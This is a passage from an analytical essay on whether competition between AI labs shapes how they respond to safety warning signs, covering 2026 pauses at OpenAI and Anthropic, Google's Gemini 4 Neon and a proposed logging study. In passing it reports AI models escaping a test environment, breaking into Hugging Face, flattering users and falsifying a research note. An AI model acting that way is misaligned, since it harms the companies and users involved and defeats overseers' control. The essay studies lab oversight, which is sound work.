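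There is no sign that staff left because OpenAI slowed down, either. The people whose departures made news, such as Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic, wanted more caution. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists resignations among the reasons OpenAI was considering a slower pace. A company competing for researchers can evidently lose them by going too fast, too.

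### Google's November

What Anthropic gave up is harder to measure because it had barely begun delaying pretraining when it announced the delay. Part of that is staff time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research experiments continue, which offsets some of the delay. According to Scripps News, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. This will slow its research for as long as the rule lasts.

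Meanwhile Google released a model that sells directly against Anthropic's. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, presented it on 18 November as frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. The available figures measure different things:

| Measure | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 (Gemini 4 Neon) | 59 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 57 (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
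| Share of what OpenRouter's users spent on Google and Anthropic, 29 November | 51.5% | 48.5% | Not included |
| Share of large companies' spending on access to AI models, per Menlo Ventures | 9% | 55% | Not given |
| Share of firms on Ramp that pay the company, October | Not given | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The index scores come from Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*, which reports that Neon ranked third overall, behind larger and slower models. Opus 5.5 beat it on two of the coding benchmarks in that article. Webtekno ranks Neon first on the Vals Index, another benchmark, but The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* ranks it second. The Free Press Journal also reports that Artificial Analysis, which compiles the first index in the table, said the gain was small over Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's model for its hardest projects.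 Neon is therefore a strong and cheap competitor to Opus 5.5, but its scores don't show that Google overtook Anthropic's best models.

The figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies, show a larger shift. CFi.CN's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google's share of the two companies' combined revenue there rose by more than 10 percentage points in a week. Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter a month earlier. Users went from spending about 33 cents on Gemini for every dollar they spent on Claude to spending $1.06.

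That number calls for some caution because it describes a single Sunday. In the Ramp data, businesses do only 6.3% of their weekly AI use on Sundays, less than half of an even daily share. OpenRouter's users also chose a service that makes switching between models easy. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic still earns about six times as much as Google from large companies.

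Anthropic's announcement can't have caused the shift, since Amodei published his essay the next day, and a pretraining delay doesn't affect the models customers can buy now. The hold on new releases might have contributed. OpenRouter credits the change mainly to Gemini's performance on difficult coding tasks, and if Anthropic has a finished model that is better at them, it is losing customers by holding that model back. Nobody outside the company knows whether it has such a model. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but he gives no amounts.

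The shift does show how quickly some customers move. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, according to Freedom Bunker, so a developer who switches to Gemini stops paying Anthropic within a day. This is a good reason to expect more race pressure over releases than over training.

Google did consider safety. It planned to give the version of Neon with advanced hacking skills only to trusted defenders, and it reported that the model passed 99.2% of its internal tests of agents' honesty. But nobody can compare this result with OpenAI's or Anthropic's without access to the tests.

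### Other explanations

Missing tests explain some of the cases well. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it launched the GPT-4o update, and it was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. But missing tests don't explain Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's releases of Sol and Astra. In those cases the tests had worked, and each company published what it had found.

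The simplest explanation is that the companies honestly thought the faults were tolerable. One way to check this is to look at what people with nothing to gain from the launch thought. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, and Apollo's objection to Claude Opus 4 concerned an early version that Anthropic then retrained. On Astra, however, Apollo was less sure than OpenAI, which wanted to sell it.

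A shortage of computing power can make a pause cheaper, because a company can use some of its idle training chips to serve customers. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had used up its capacity, according to Siddiqui. The shortage may have reduced the cost of the halt later that month, but it doesn't explain the halt, which began with an escaped agent, or why OpenAI would abandon a training run it had already paid for. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also traced the August pause to a model's escape from its test environment.

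Anthropic's delay is more open to this kind of doubt because no incident prompted it. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Anthropic also reassigned more than 100 people, which would be a lot to do just to disguise a routine gap, though it could reverse the reassignment in January.

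Lawsuits and regulators give companies reasons for caution that have nothing to do with rivals. A break-in at another company exposes a developer to legal action in a way that a falsified research note does not. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic paused work after break-ins, and usually disclosed lesser faults and released their models anyway. But legal risk doesn't seem to make a company careful in general, since OpenAI was already facing at least 18 cases over ChatGPT when it released Sol.

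Stock market listings could make developers either more cautious or more hurried. A company about to sell shares wants to avoid scandals, and afterwards it has to meet investors' expectations every quarter. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, and announced its delay 11 days later. This suggests the listing did not make Anthropic hurry, but UA.News treats the timing as sensitive, and shareholders may value a reputation for responsibility. Altman said in September that safety concerns made it a bad time to list OpenAI. The company's trouble raising money at the price it wanted is now a second possible explanation for the postponement.

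Finally, a monopolist would also want revenue and be tempted to launch a model with a tolerable fault, but competition makes the temptation stronger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns 100 a month and that a new model would add 10. A monopolist that holds the model back for a month loses 10. A company with rivals might also lose 5% of its customers for a year, which costs another 60, making its total loss seven times as large. Ordinary commercial motives and race pressure are therefore hard to separate by looking at what companies did, because both push companies to launch sooner.

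In September, Altman told staff at a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, Siddiqui reports. This is rare evidence that competition mattered to him, since he would otherwise have had no need to involve rivals. Two weeks later, after the agent's escape, OpenAI halted most of its leading work alone. Competition may thus affect precautionary slowdowns more than responses to a fresh incident. Anthropic's delay is an exception, although one commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic felt able to slow down because its Chinese competitors had fallen further behind. If so, competition influenced that decision too.

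### Cases that stay private

All of these comparisons rely on cases that became public, and companies decide which ones do. A pause that stops hundreds of researchers from working is hard to keep quiet, whereas one engineer can add a filter without anyone outside the team noticing. The next table gives an invented example in which developers find 100 warning signs, half of them while a rival is close behind. Race pressure raises the share that they patch instead of pausing from 60% to 80%. The public hears about 10% of the patches and 80% of the pauses.

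| | Rival close | No rival close |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 50 | 50 |
| Patched | 40 | 30 |
| Stopped and investigated | 10 | 20 |
| Patches that become public | 4 | 3 |
| Stops that become public | 8 | 16 |
| Patches as a share of public cases | 33% | 16% |

Someone who saw only the public cases would think developers patch about a quarter of warning signs, when they really patch 70%. They would still see the effect of race pressure. But suppose a company with a rival close behind is also more secretive and reveals only 3% of its patches. Patches would then make up 13% of the public cases under pressure and 16% without it, so race pressure would appear to make companies slightly more careful.

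The link between public attention and stopping has the same weakness. If companies often stop work over private warning signs and say nothing, the six cases without public attention leave out the decisions that would contradict that link. OpenAI stopped using its long-horizon model before anyone outside knew of the problem, and the case is known only because OpenAI chose to write about it.

### What a better study would record

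A good study would start from the warning signs instead of the responses. Several companies would keep a log with an entry for every sign above an agreed level of seriousness, written on the day someone found it. Each entry would record:

- what the model did and how serious the staff thought it was, before they chose a response;
- the responses they considered, who decided, and how long any investigation lasted;
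- the company's own launch date at that point, and any rival launch it expected.

Outside reviewers would then read the transcripts and rate how serious each sign was, without knowing its date or how the developer responded. If staff consistently rated signs as milder than the reviewers did when a rival was about to launch, that would be evidence that race pressure was affecting staff's judgement. Neither the public cases nor interviews can show this effect.

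Launches that took competitors by surprise would be the most useful to study. If Google released a model that Anthropic and OpenAI had not expected, researchers could compare the investigations open at both companies that day with similar ones from a month earlier, and see whether staff closed them sooner. Because the timing of the surprise would be unrelated to the warning signs, the comparison would come close to randomly assigning competitive pressure, which nobody can do.

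A study would need about 80 decisions made when a rival was close and 80 made when none was to distinguish reliably between patching 60% of warning signs and patching 80%. Companies find enough warning signs for such a study. OpenAI's monitor flagged 73 serious cases for Sol in one set of replayed tasks alone. But many flags might lead to a single decision, and decisions by the same few managers are not independent.

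Companies will be reluctant to share such a log with each other, and competition law may forbid them to share launch plans. Embedded evaluators could keep the log inside each company and publish only the combined results. The lawsuits over GPT-4o may produce dated internal messages sooner, but only from one company and only about models that people say harmed them, so the messages would leave out the warning signs that OpenAI caught in time.
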